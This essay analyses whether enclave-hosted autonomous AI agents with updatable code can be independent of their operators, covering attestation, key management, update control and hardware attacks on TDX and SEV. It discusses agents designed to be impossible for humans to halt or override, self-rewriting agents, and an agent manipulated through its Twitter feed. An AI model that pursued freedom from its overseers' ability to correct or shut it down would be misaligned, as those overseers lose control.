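# Whether an autonomous agent whose code can be updated can be independent of its operator

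## How an enclave ties an agent's keys to its code

An autonomous AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions and then carries them out through accounts, wallets and other software, with no person approving each step. People have put such agents in charge of social media accounts and investment portfolios, often promising that the agent decides for itself. Outsiders have little reason to believe this, because whoever set the agent up normally has its passwords too, and a payment from that person looks exactly like one from the agent. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) cites cases in which developers impersonated their own agents for money.

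One technical answer is to run the agent inside an enclave, which is an area of a processor, or an isolated virtual machine, that the machine's owner cannot read or alter while it runs. The agent's passwords are created inside the enclave and stay there, and the hardware signs a statement that identifies the code holding them. No person can then take over the agent unless that code provides a way. But developers fix bugs and change models, and if new code can inherit the old code's passwords, whoever chooses the new code has power over the agent. How much power they have depends on how keys are tied to code.

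### The agent and the people around it

Grigor and colleagues define an agent as a language model, called the core, paired with a set of tools it may call. The two run in a loop. The model reads the transcript so far, writes some output and requests tool calls, then reads the transcript again with the results added at the end. In practice, an ordinary program called the control loop assembles the transcript and calls the tools. It also gives the model a prompt containing the developer's standing instructions and a memory of data stored from earlier sessions. The agent keys are the secret keys and passwords that control the agent's wallet, accounts and stored data.

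Controlling any one of these parts can be enough to control the agent. A person with the agent's keys can bypass the model, and a person who can edit the prompt may not need the keys.

Three parties could have that control. The developer writes the code and publishes new versions. The operator deploys and runs the agent, and is often also the developer. The owner of the host machine, commonly a cloud provider, supplies the hardware. Grigor and colleagues treat the operator and the machine's owner as a single adversary, the "host", who may swap the model, tamper with its inputs, invent outputs, or suppress the ones that look bad.

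TEE_HEE, a Twitter bot, illustrates what it takes to shut an agent's operators out of its accounts. The AI company Nous Research built it with people from Teleport and Flashbots, and put its control loop, memory and accounts inside an enclave. The wallet was easy because the program could generate the private key itself and never send it anywhere. The Twitter account was harder because a human had opened it. The human therefore gave the enclave program the passwords, and the program checked that the linked email account had no recovery option and replaced the email password with a new one it generated. It then replaced the Twitter password in the same way, removed the phone number and connected apps, and ended every open session. After that, Twitter's password reset emails went to an inbox that only the program could open.

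The language model ran outside the enclave, through a commercial service called OpenRouter, and the builders acknowledge that they trusted OpenRouter to run their queries faithfully. The operator could also still switch the machine off, because an enclave prevents the machine's owner from reading or altering a program but not from cutting the power.

### Measurement

Intel's version of the technology for whole virtual machines, and the one TEE_HEE used, is Trust Domain Extensions, or TDX. In the specification that Intel (2025) publishes for it, a protected virtual machine runs in a processor mode that shields its memory and processor state from all other software. "All other software" includes the hypervisor, the program with which the machine's owner starts and manages virtual machines. The processor encrypts the protected memory, and the hypervisor has no access to the encryption keys.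 (Attackers who can physically get at the machine are another matter: as Flashbots notes, manufacturers leave them out of their threat model.)

Isolation protects a malicious program as well as an honest one, so outsiders need to know which program is inside. The hardware therefore takes a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash, or short fingerprint, of the code and settings loaded into the enclave. Changing a single character of either changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second program with the same fingerprint.

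TDX spreads the measurement over five registers. One of them, MRTD, covers the initial contents of the virtual machine, and it closes for good when the hypervisor finishes building the machine. The other four, RTMR0 to RTMR3, start at zero and fill up while the machine boots. Software cannot write a value of its choice into them. It can only extend them by the rule

RTMR_new = SHA384(RTMR_old || x)

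where x stands for the new item's hash, || joins two strings end to end, and SHA384 is the hash function. Since every value depends on all the earlier ones, a program that starts late in the boot cannot erase the record of what started before it. Each layer measures the next before handing over, so an altered kernel leaves its trace before its first instruction runs.

Each platform has its own convention for which layer goes into which run-time register. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents* lists one layout. *Dstack* (Zhou, Wang and Yin, 2025) describes a slightly different one for dstack, an open-source framework for running ordinary packaged applications inside TDX, which TEE_HEE also used.

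| Register | Google Cloud | dstack, as Zhou and colleagues describe it |
|---|---|---|
| MRTD | Virtual firmware | Virtual firmware |
| RTMR0 | Firmware configuration | Virtual hardware configuration |
| RTMR1 | Boot loader | Linux kernel |
| RTMR2 | Kernel and its command line | Root filesystem |
| RTMR3 | Left to the user | The application and its key management service |

On dstack, RTMR3 records the agent, and the other registers establish that it runs on a known operating system. None of the registers records a model that the agent queries over the network.

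A measurement is only as useful as the link between its hash and readable source code. To make that link, someone has to compile the published source and get the same program, bit for bit. Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026) tried this for 115 enclave deployments in *They don't care about this*. They could not check 88 of them because the developers had not published both source code and a reference to compare against. They reproduced the measurements for ten of the remaining 27, three of them only with unpublished help from the developers. For the other 91% of deployments, an outsider has to take on trust what the hashed program contains.

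Even when an enclave's code can be perfectly linked to its source, someone still has to read the source to learn what the code does. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a paper on using enclaves for services that route model queries, describes the guarantee as "code identity, not benignity". TEE_HEE is a harmless example. Its code printed the account credentials to a log seven days after launch so that a human administrator could recover the account. The builders announced this and published the source, but nobody could have learned it from the hash alone.

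### Attestation

The registers are inside a machine whose owner the outsider may not trust. Attestation reports the registers' contents in a form that the owner cannot forge. On TDX, it works as follows.

1. The program in the enclave asks for a report. The report contains the register values plus 64 bytes that the program may fill as it likes, called the report data.
2. The processor protects the report with a secret that only the processor can use, so for the moment only software on the same machine can check it.
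3. A separate enclave, the quoting enclave, checks the report and signs its contents. The signing key has a certificate that leads back to Intel. The signed result is called a quote.
4. Anyone, anywhere, can now check the signature and compare the register values with the ones they expect.

*RFC 9334*, an architecture document from the internet standards body IETF, names the roles in attestation. The attester produces evidence about itself, the verifier appraises the evidence against a policy, and the relying party decides whether to trust the attester. A cautious user can be both verifier and relying party, and so can a server that has secrets to give out.

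The 64 free bytes of report data are essential because without them a quote proves only that some genuine enclave runs the expected code, and an impostor could copy the quote and present it as their own. As zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* (2025) explains, the enclave program generates a fresh key pair, puts the public key (or a hash of it) into the report data and only then requests the quote. A client that connects using that public key knows it is talking to the program in the quote, because nobody else has the matching private key. Including a random number from the client in the same field rules out an old quote. TEE_HEE's builders put the name of the Twitter account in this field and had the program request the quote immediately after the password change, which tied the account to the code.

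### Keys that outlast a restart

If an enclave never restarted, it would almost be enough for the program to generate its keys, keep them in protected memory and prove with a quote that it had done so. But machines crash and lose their memory, so the agent has to save its secrets, encrypted, on an ordinary disk and get the decryption key back after a restart. Something must then decide whether the program requesting the key is entitled to it. The two common arrangements differ in who decides.

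The processor ties a chip-bound key to the agent's code. The program requests a sealing key from the TDX hardware, which derives it from a secret unique to that machine and from the program's measurements. The same program gets the same key after a restart on the same machine, but a different and useless one on any other machine. Intel's specification describes these keys as not migratable. The request also specifies which measurement registers are used to derive the key. If an agent includes every register, only its exact code can get the key. An agent on dstack that left out RTMR3 would share its key with every other application running on the same operating system image on that machine, including any the operator chose to start.

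The advantage of this approach is that it involves no outside party, but if the machine fails, the only means of decrypting the agent's wallet key is lost and nobody can reach the money. Zhou and colleagues, using Intel's older SGX enclaves as their example, add that the root secret in the chip cannot change, so once an attacker has extracted it, patching the original flaw does not make that chip safe again.

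The alternative is a separate key management service that gives the agent's keys only to enclaves with an approved measurement. When an enclave starts, it presents a quote and receives the keys if the quote passes. The enclave can run on any suitable machine, so the agent can move when hardware fails or when someone discovers a flaw in it. In dstack, the service's own nodes also run in enclaves, and they can split the root key among themselves so that breaking into fewer than a set number of them reveals nothing about it.

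In zkSecurity's account of a dstack boot, the setup program hashes the application's configuration file, extends RTMR3 with the result, marks the measurement as finished, and only then requests keys. The service therefore has the application's fingerprint before it releases any keys. These include the key to the encrypted disk and a key for digital signatures, which together are most of what an agent owns.

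In dstack, the service derives an application's keys from the service's root key and the application's identifier. By default the identifier is a hash of the original configuration file, and it stays the same when the configuration later changes. The keys are therefore tied to the identifier, and a separate check determines which code may receive them. The check uses an approved-code list, the record of the measurements allowed to receive the agent keys. dstack keeps this list in a smart contract, which is a program on a blockchain.

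### One wallet, two versions

Suppose an agent manages a wallet. Version 1 has measurement A, and the approved-code list contains only A. When the operator starts version 1, the agent measures itself, generates a fresh key pair and sends the key management service a quote containing A and the public key. The service verifies Intel's signature, finds A on the list and sends the wallet key K over the connection that the quote authenticates. The agent can now sign payments from the wallet's address, and people deposit money there.

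A month later the developer writes version 2, which has measurement B, and the operator starts it on the same machine. Version 2 runs and gets a quote as genuine as version 1's, but B is not on the list, so the service withholds K. Version 2 could generate its own wallet, but that wallet would have a different address and no money in it. The operator owns the machine and may have written both versions, but still cannot reach the deposits.

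Then something adds B to the list. Version 2 makes the same request and receives K, the same key for the same address, so code that no depositor had seen when they paid in now controls the deposits. Version 1 also keeps its access unless somebody removes A from the list. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX (2026)*, a design for serving privately fine-tuned models from an enclave, relies on a fixed image for now and leaves this changeover to future work. Under its proposal, both parties would separately approve the new version, the new instance would receive the key only after passing its checks, and the old instance would lose its authorization once it had handled its outstanding requests.

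All the protection in this example came from the service's refusal, which was a matter of policy. zkSecurity found that the key management service in dstack's testing setup had no rule about updates and returned the original keys whatever the new measurement was. An operator could add a script to the configuration, restart, and have the script read out the application's secrets. The altered configuration did produce a different hash in RTMR3, but nothing checked that hash against a list of approved hashes.

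Suppose that before paying in, a depositor checked version 1's quote, rebuilt the program from source, got A, and read the code closely enough to be sure that no person could use it to move the money. Those findings remain correct after B joins the list, but they don't protect the deposit. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that enclave hardware in general preserves the integrity of code while it runs but cannot by itself stop an administrator from deploying different code. A quote identifies only the program that holds the keys now. To learn which programs may hold them later, the depositor has to find out how the agent stores its keys and, if a service hands them out, who can write to the list.

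## What operator independence means, and why an update path seems to defeat it

Anyone who can write to the approved-code list could change the agent. Whether the agent is still independent of its operator depends on what "independent" means, and people use the word in very different ways. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent operationally independent if it can do its tasks without real-time human oversight. An agent could meet that standard on a server whose operator has every password. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025), based on interviews with people who build and study blockchain-based agents, distinguishes autonomous agents, which act without continuous oversight but which someone may still be able to take over, from sovereign agents, which work where no higher power can override their decisions. Most agents with update paths fall somewhere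 between those two definitions.

### Update control

A group, which may be a single person, has update control over an agent if it can cause code of its choosing to hold the agent keys at a later time. A developer who has never released a second version still has update control if nothing would stop them from releasing one. Update control also doesn't require an approved-code list, because someone who learns an agent's password can type it into any program they like, and so has update control over that account.

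The power to block an update is different from the power to make one. Suppose the list changes only when two of four signers agree. Any two signers then have update control, and each of the six possible pairs is an update authority, meaning a smallest group that can complete an update together. One signer can't force a change, and can't prevent one either, because blocking an update takes three refusals.

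Update control comes in weaker and stronger forms, which differ along five dimensions.

| Dimension | The operator has a free hand | The operator is constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Who must agree | One developer signs | Several signers or many token holders must approve |
| Notice | The change takes effect at once | The change waits out a public delay |
| What may change | Anything | Only what a fixed specification leaves open |
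| Who can refuse or leave | Nobody | The people affected can veto the change or withdraw first |
| Visibility | The record is private | Anyone can see each newly approved measurement |

These dimensions depend on each other. A week's notice does not help a depositor who cannot withdraw or never hears of the change. A public record of approved measurements helps little if the developer has not published the corresponding source code.

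### Five claims of independence

People who describe an agent as independent could mean any of the following.

1. Nobody is altering the agent now. The published code holds the keys, and no person is using them alongside it.
2. Nobody can alter it without notice. Someone may have update control, but the public learns of every change a stated time before it takes effect.
3. No single party can alter it. No person or organization has update control alone.
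4. The operator cannot alter it. The operator lacks update control even when acting together with everyone the operator can sway.
5. Nobody can ever alter it. No group of any size has update control, now or later.

If nobody can ever alter the agent, the other four claims are also true. Those four do not form a single ranking from weak to strong. If an operator shares a multisig with two old friends who sign whatever they receive, no single party can alter the agent alone, but the operator can still get it altered. If a foundation unconnected to the operator holds the only update key, the operator cannot alter the agent, but the foundation can do so alone. A developer who can change everything alone after a month's public wait can truthfully promise only that nobody will alter the agent without notice.

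The claims also need different evidence. A fresh attestation quote, along with source code that someone has read, supports the claim that nobody is altering the agent now. A smart contract's rules can show how many signatures a change needs and how long it must wait, if the contract is the only way to change the agent. Neither the quote nor the contract can show whether the signers have personal ties to the operator.

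Each claim of independence also needs a scope, meaning the set of decisions it covers. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) discusses Freysa, an experiment in which people tried to talk an agent into releasing a prize fund. Persuasion was the only way to override the agent's decisions about the fund, but the agent made no other decisions. An agent may be independent in its use of a wallet but not in its use of a social media account.

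### Steering and halting

Steering an agent means making it do something the person steering has chosen, while halting it means stopping it from doing anything. The five claims are about steering, and a claim includes protection from halting only if that is explicit.

Hu and Rong focus instead on whether one party can halt a system. They define sovereignty as "the practical absence of unilateral override power over a system's continued existence". They count unchangeable code among the things that make a system hard to override, but an agent on one rented machine does not meet their definition, however well the enclave protects its keys.

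Few agents could meet that definition, because there are many ways to halt one. An interviewee told Hu and colleagues that most of today's agents fail when they lose their data feeds or access to outside services. Qu and colleagues add that a developer who shares a wallet with an agent can withdraw the money it needs to run.

Even the systems that look hardest to stop may have a kill switch. Spore.fun is a platform on which agents issue their own tokens and create new agents. Hu and Rong place it close to the sovereign end of their scale because, they write, not even the original developers can terminate a running agent. However, one person Hu and colleagues interviewed said that Spore.fun's server stops running an agent if the market value of its token falls for two weeks. No developer has to decide to stop the agent, but anyone rich enough to push the token's price down for that long could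 trigger the shutdown.

Anyone who can steer an agent can normally halt it too. A developer who can install any program can install one that does nothing, and can take the old version off the list. Being able to halt an agent isn't enough to steer it, though a well-timed halt can come close. Suppose an agent that votes in an organization's ballots announces that it will oppose its operator's proposal on Friday. The operator switches the machine off on Friday morning and on again on Saturday, and so gets the result they wanted from the ballot without making the agent do anything.

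Hu and colleagues argue that a kill switch defeats the purpose of building an agent that requires no trust in people, because it keeps a human in central control. That is true if the purpose was to build an agent that nobody could stop. A depositor who mainly fears theft has less reason to object, because a switch that can only halt the agent doesn't let the operator take the money. The depositor will still want a way to withdraw while the agent is off.

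### The argument from update paths

An enclave alone does not stop a developer from deploying different code, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, and this suggests a general argument against calling any updatable agent independent:

1. An agent is independent only if its operator cannot determine its conduct.
2. Whoever chooses the code that holds the agent's keys determines its conduct.
3. An update path gives some person that choice.
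4. That person is the operator, or someone the operator can sway.

An agent with an update path is therefore not independent. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

Premise 2 seems wrong about language models. TEE_HEE's builders wrote its control loop, but they did not write its tweets, which depended on how the model responded to its memory and surroundings. On this view, choosing an agent's code influences how it behaves but does not dictate each thing it says or does.

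This is a fair description of the code that developers usually choose, but they can choose other code. Version 2 of an agent could contain no model at all, just ten lines that send the wallet's balance to the developer's address. Someone who can choose any code can therefore determine any particular act of the agent, even if all their earlier choices left it plenty of discretion. The objection gains force only when something limits what the new code may do.

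Premise 2 also does not work in reverse, because someone can still determine what an agent does even when nobody can choose new code for it. Suzuki (2026) built such an agent in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*. It is a small neural network with 416 weights, and a fixed formula derives all of them from the agent's private key. A program on a test network of the Solana blockchain stores a fingerprint of the weights and checks the weights in use against it at every step. Suzuki tested the program by substituting different weights, and it rejected them. On 2 August 2026 Suzuki irreversibly gave up the authority to change the program, which anyone can verify on the chain.

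The private key, however, is stored unencrypted on the operator's computer. Anyone who has the key can exercise the agent's full authority, and Suzuki lists its theft as a risk that the design accepts. The operator already has access to the key, so freezing the agent's code would block new code without preventing the operator from using that authority.

Premise 3 assumes that a person chooses which code inherits the keys. Qu and colleagues describe a scale of four levels. At the first, a human sponsor pays for everything; at the second, the agent earns enough to cover its own costs; at the third, it copies itself from host to host. At the fourth, it also monitors its own performance, proposes changes to its code, tests and deploys them, and rolls back the ones that fail. If the agent's present code alone determines which code inherits the keys, then the update path gives no person that choice.

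Letting an agent rewrite itself may still give the choice of updates to whoever can influence the agent. One of Hu and colleagues' interviewees recalled that adversaries had filled a Spore.fun agent's Twitter feed with mentions of "Betty's token" until the agent treated the token as its own. Such an agent might be as easy to mislead about its next version. Anyone who could reliably persuade it to adopt a particular update would have update control, and an operator who wrote its original instructions would know better than most how to persuade it. The objection therefore succeeds only for an agent that can rewrite itself and also resist persuasion.

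An agent may also have an update path that nobody can use. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes an imagined future standard for bequeathing agents, but the problem it starts from already exists on blockchains. An agent's owner can die or lose the key, and nothing on the chain shows whether an inactive owner is dead. If the only copy of an update key is gone, the agent is as unchangeable as an immutable image. But this gives outsiders no assurance, because they can't know that the key is gone or rule out that someone, such as an heir, will find another copy.

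Premise 4 is the most doubtful because it is about people, and an update path doesn't in general make it true. The update key can belong to someone with good reasons to resist the operator. One of Hu and colleagues' interviewees suggested a counselor or a multisig group that could co-sign an agent's upgrade or freeze the agent. The depositors could also hold the key themselves. The agent would then depend on the people whose money it manages, which is not the kind of dependence that worried them.

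A defender of premise 4 can reply that the operator has many ways to sway the people who hold the key. The operator who sets up the agent probably picks the first signers and may pay them. Signers who cannot read the code must rely mostly on the developer, who is often also the operator, to explain what the new version does. Outsiders also have trouble telling whether the signers are separate people. In Hu and Fangting's fictional future, an agent satisfies every ownership check by supplying a verified human owner whom nobody can ever meet. An operator could likewise fill a list of signers with people nobody can meet, because a signature proves only that somebody used the key.

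These are reasons to check who the signers are, but they don't show that every signer gives in. If enough signers to block a change understand the code and are willing to refuse, the operator can propose any version but cannot choose which one gets the keys. The argument is strongest when a developer signs updates alone, because the person in premise 4 is then the developer, who is often also the operator.

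### A power the operator never uses

Premise 1 makes independence depend on what the operator *can* do. A defender of updatable agents may find this too strict. If the operator has left the agent alone since launch, the agent made every trade and wrote every post without interference, and the unused update key did not change any of them.

This is correct about the past, but it is less useful to somebody deciding whether to rely on the agent tomorrow. Nous Research points out that developers may promise to forget passwords or not to interfere, but nobody can verify the promise. The power to update the agent can also serve other people's purposes, because a thief can steal the update key and, as Hu and Rong note, a regulator can compel a company to modify its service. An operator who lacks this power cannot lose it to a thief or be compelled to use it.

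*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) presents an economic theory of powers like this one. It starts from the fact that no contract can cover everything. The rights that a contract lists are specific rights. The rest are residual rights of control, which the paper defines as the right to control every aspect of an asset that the owner has not explicitly given away by contract. In its example, a publisher hires a printer to produce a certain number of copies of a book. The book sells well and the publisher wants more, but the contract has no provision for a second print run, so whoever owns the printing press decides whether to do one.

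An update key resembles the ownership of the press. The published code is like the contract, since it settles what the agent will do in the cases its developer foresaw. The model handles other cases as best it can, and whoever holds the update key can step in if they dislike the result. There are good reasons to want someone to have that power. Hu and Fangting cite work by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield that treats AI alignment as an incomplete contract, and on their reading the person in charge fills the gaps by watching the system and correcting it.

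The printer may refuse a second run but still has to deliver the copies in the contract, whereas the holder of an unrestricted update key can change terms already in the code. New code can fix a bug that nobody foresaw, and it can just as easily remove the withdrawal function that persuaded people to deposit. A depositor might be able to sue, but by then the new code has the keys. An unrestricted update key is therefore closer to a power to rewrite the contract without the other side's signature than to a residual right. It becomes a residual right in Grossman and Hart's sense only if something the key holder cannot change, such as a fixed specification for all new versions, protects the terms already in the code.

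Grossman and Hart also argue that an owner cannot credibly commit to intervening only selectively, because residual rights are by definition powers that nobody could specify in advance. A developer who promises to use the update key only for security fixes has this problem. If the developer could define a security fix precisely enough, a smart contract could enforce the definition and depositors would not need the promise. As long as nobody can write that definition, depositors are relying on the developer's judgment about what counts as a security fix.

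A power can change what happens even if it is never used. In Grossman and Hart's model, two firms first make investments tailored to their relationship and later bargain over the decisions their contract left open. The owner of an asset can refuse to cooperate, so ownership affects how the firms divide the gains. Both firms foresee this, so ownership also affects how much they invest. An update key could have the same effect. Suppose a business can spend $30,000 to connect its systems to an agent and would then earn $50,000 from the connection. Once the business has spent the money, the holder of the update key can threaten to break the connection. If the two sides would then split the $50,000 evenly, the business would get back only $25,000 of the $30,000 it spent. Foreseeing this, the business never makes a worthwhile investment, even though nobody has used the key.

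Taking the key away from the developer also has a drawback. In the same model, the party that loses control also invests differently, and a developer who cannot release new versions has little reason to keep working on the agent.

Premise 1 is therefore the right standard for the claim that the operator cannot alter the agent. The defender's point about the unused key supports only the claim that nobody is altering the agent now, which an honest operator with an update key can make. That may be all a reader of the agent's posts wants to know, but a depositor needs to know much more.

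### TEE_HEE's seven days

TEE_HEE's independence was set to end after seven days, when its code would release the account credentials. Phala, the company behind dstack, wrote in its post *TEE Meme Coin Community* that the bot went live at 3:16 p.m. Pacific time on 29 October 2024, so the release was due on 5 November. Nous Research announced the release under the heading "Safety and Upgradeability". Elsewhere in the announcement, the builders wrote that the administrator could use the credentials to recover the account or hand it to a new AI.

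Under the same heading, the builders wrote that they "truly cannot tamper with or modify this AI" or interfere with its account, although they could "pull the power plug" on the one machine that ran it. They put no time limit on this claim, but it is consistent with the planned release only if it refers to the first week.

The release was an update path, even though it involved no new version of the program, because an administrator who has the passwords can give them to any code. Strictly speaking, the administrator had update control from launch, since they only had to wait. The claims of independence can be true only if they include an end date, and the table shows how each claim applies to the week before the release and, separately, to the time after it.

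| Claim | 29 October to 5 November 2024 | After the release |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is altering the agent now | True, as far as outsiders could check | Outsiders could no longer check |
| Nobody can alter it without notice | True | False, since the administrator could act unannounced |
| No single party can alter it | True | False |
| The operator cannot alter it | True | False |
| Nobody can ever alter it | False, since the code already contained the release | False |

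Even in the first week, outsiders could not check everything. Phala acknowledged that the operating system image was not yet fully reproducible from its source. The application's configuration file contained access keys for outside services, so the builders could not publish it. Phala instead offered a zero-knowledge proof that the file with the measured hash named the published program. The proof kept the rest of the file hidden.

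An accurate claim would have been roughly that, until 5 November 2024, no person could post from the account or change the program behind it, although OpenRouter, which supplied the model's answers, could alter them and the operators could switch the machine off. That is a real form of independence, but a limited and temporary one.

After the release, the enclave could still have produced valid quotes for the same code, but they would have been of little use because a new tweet might have come from either the program or an administrator with the password. The release covered only the account credentials, not the Ethereum key. The builders pointed out that an agent could sign its tweets with such a key, so that readers would count only the signed ones as the agent's own. An administrator with the Twitter password could then have posted anything, but could not have signed it with the key.

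## Images that nobody can change

One reply to the argument from update paths is to accept it and build an agent that has none. An immutable image is an enclave program set up so that only its original measurement can ever hold the agent keys. The developer can still write new versions, but each one starts without the old agent's wallet and accounts. (TEE_HEE was not an immutable image, because its own code gave the account away after a week.)

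A developer can build an immutable image by having a processor seal the keys so that only one program on one chip can use them, or by using a key management service and permanently removing the owner of its approved-code list.

### Keys sealed to one chip

An agent with chip-bound keys starts up like this:

1. The developer publishes the source code, and the operator runs the compiled program in an enclave.
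2. The program creates the agent keys inside the enclave.
3. It requests a sealing key that depends on every measurement register.
4. It encrypts the agent keys with the sealing key and saves them to disk.
5. After a restart, it requests the sealing key again and decrypts the agent keys. Only this program on this chip can do so.

Nobody ever has the power to approve new code, so depositors don't have to trust anyone to give it up.

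An outsider can check most of this by reading the source code, after rebuilding it and confirming that the result matches the measurement in the quote. The quote's report data should contain the wallet's public key, and the request for the sealing key must cover every register. No part of the code may send the agent's keys out of the enclave, even as a backup. If a function exports them in an emergency, anyone who can declare an emergency can move the keys to new code. The code must also not load settings or scripts that would let someone change the agent's behavior from outside.

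### A list without an owner

With a key management service, the developer starts out with the power to approve new code and then gives it up:

1. The developer puts the approved-code list in a smart contract. The contract has an owner, which is an account whose signature can change the list.
2. The owner adds measurement A.
3. The operator starts the agent, which receives its keys from the service.
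4. The owner sends one last transaction, which replaces the owner's address with one that nobody has the key to. The contract now rejects every attempt to change the list, including the developer's.

Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain that pool users' money to hide who paid whom. Its developers gave up control of the code in 2020. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Judge Don Willett (2024) writes that more than 1,100 people took part in a ceremony after which at least twenty of the contracts could never be changed again.

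Anyone can look up a contract's owner on the blockchain, but an empty owner field doesn't prove that nobody can change the contract. Many developers place a second contract, called a proxy, in front of the main one. The proxy keeps the users' data and balances while the developer swaps the program behind it, as Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* explains. If the approved-code list is behind a proxy, whoever controls the proxy can replace it with a list that has an owner. Nobody can add a proxy to a contract that started without one.

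An outsider has to examine every measurement that has ever been on the list, including those since removed. Suppose the developer approved image Z's measurement for one day in March, removed it, approved image A's and then gave up ownership. A service like dstack's ties keys to the application's identifier, so Z received the same wallet key that A has now. If Z copied that key to the developer's laptop, the developer may still have it, even though the list is now frozen. The blockchain records every measurement, but the developer may not have published the source code for each.

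### The chip or the service

Both constructions have the serious weakness that keys bound to a chip are lost if the chip is destroyed. Zhou and colleagues call this arrangement a single point of failure. It also makes the operator's power to halt the agent more dangerous. An operator who destroys the only chip that can decrypt the wallet key makes the deposits permanently unreachable. The operator can't take the money but can threaten to destroy the chip, and depositors might pay to prevent that.

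Portable keys remain usable if a machine breaks, but the service that hands them out has its own code and owners. In the design that Zhou and colleagues describe, a smart contract holds the fingerprints of the programs that the service's nodes may run. Anyone who can add a fingerprint to that contract could install a version of the service that ignores the agent's frozen list and gives the keys to anybody. Depositors would then gain little from the developer having given up control of the list. An outsider therefore has to repeat every check for the service: its source code, its measurement, the owner of its contract and the history of approved versions.

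The service's developers could give up their control too. Zhou and colleagues keep the service's code small, so freezing it is less likely to preserve a serious bug. But they also assume that attackers will break some enclaves, and they want the service to be able to replace its keys when that happens. A frozen service can replace them only in ways its developers anticipated.

The service's nodes also have to keep the root key, from which all applications' keys derive, safe and available. In the simplest version, the first node generates the root key and copies it to other nodes once they have proved what code they run. The key then survives as long as one node does, but breaking into any one node exposes it. Splitting the key among the nodes prevents a single break-in from exposing it, but the key is lost if too many nodes disappear.

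An agent could also do without a service and pass its keys directly to another enclave that proves it has the same measurement. No outside owner would be involved, and the agent would survive as long as one copy was running. This comes closest to escaping the dilemma, but a single forged quote would be enough to get the keys. The agent therefore relies on every chip in the world that can produce a valid quote, whereas a chip-bound agent relies only on the chip it runs on.

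### What changes underneath a fixed image

Processor vendors repair flaws by issuing new firmware and then withdrawing trust from the old version. Checking an Intel quote yields a trust status for the machine. The highest status is UpToDate, which a machine loses if it misses an important update. The developer of an immutable image has to decide before launch whether the key service will still accept such a machine. If the service requires the highest status, Intel's decisions determine which machines may run the agent, and an operator can keep the agent from getting its keys by not installing a patch. If the service accepts older firmware, an operator can leave a known flaw unpatched and use it to extract the keys.

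New flaws keep appearing. *SKYFALL*, an attack on AMD processors, lets software that controls the host read data from protected virtual machines, partly by exploiting gaps in AMD's fixes for an earlier family of attacks. Some flaws expose secrets that no update can replace. In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* showed how software alone can extract the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan chips.

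In a cloud, the provider also supplies the virtual firmware that starts the agent's machine, and on TDX, the MRTD register records its measurement. If the provider replaces this firmware, the same agent gets a different measurement, so a frozen list or a sealing key bound to MRTD will lock it out. Leaving MRTD out of the check avoids the lockout but removes the protection against altered firmware. Google publishes its compiled firmware and signs the measurements but does not publish the source, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at Ritual, a company building a blockchain that uses enclaves. An outsider can confirm that an agent started with Google's firmware, but can learn what the firmware does only by reverse engineering it.

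An immutable image also keeps the version of the attestation protocol it launched with, even after the protocol changes. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarizes a study of encrypted connections that rely on attestation, led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. The researchers tested seven ways of tying an attestation quote to a connection, and none stopped an attacker from diverting a client to a compromised machine. A standards group is working on the protocol.

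A program usually verifies the websites and services it connects to by checking their certificates against a built-in list of authorities, whose own certificates expire. A fixed agent that cannot update this list will eventually lose its connections one by one, even if every service it uses stays in business.

The hardware also has an end date. In October 2026 Intel announced that it would stop offering SGX, its older enclave technology, after its Diamond Rapids processors. *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Intel will support existing machines into the early 2030s. The developer of an immutable SGX agent can't move it to TDX, because the converted program would have a new measurement.

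### Attacks on the hardware

Since September 2025, researchers have published four attacks that use cheap devices to defeat server enclaves. All four require physical access to the machine. The table draws on the Ritual engineer's account of WireTap, a KU Leuven press release about Battering RAM, and the researchers' own descriptions of *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) and *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026).

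| Attack | Disclosed | Technology affected | Cost of equipment | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | September 2025 | Intel SGX, with older DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | Forged SGX quotes |
| Battering RAM | 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV, with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Extracted protected data |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with current DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Forged SGX and TDX quotes, extracted keys |
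| DDRop | September 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | $159 | Read protected memory and forged a measurement on TDX |

These attacks threaten both kinds of immutable image. WireTap used a forged quote to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain whose nodes share a secret, and received that secret. An agent that gives its keys to any identical copy is vulnerable to the same attack. Chip-bound keys are vulnerable too, because Chuang and colleagues extracted a node's private key from a Secret Network enclave without forging anything. They also broke the guarantees of every application that relies on dstack, including on machines with UpToDate status.

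The DDRop attack can succeed without leaving a visible trace on its victim. On TDX in its default mode, De Meulemeester and colleagues copied a protected machine's memory and then restored the original data, after which its attestation looked the same as before. They also gave their own virtual machine the measurement of a legitimate program, which works even in TDX's stronger protection mode. The attacker needs control of the server's software and brief, one-time physical access to the hardware (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026).

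The vendors do not plan to fix the chips now in use. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats its position that such physical attacks are out of scope, and in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD announces no mitigations for the same reason. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not change the memory encryption with an update. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that fixing the TEE.fail and Battering RAM attacks requires new hardware.

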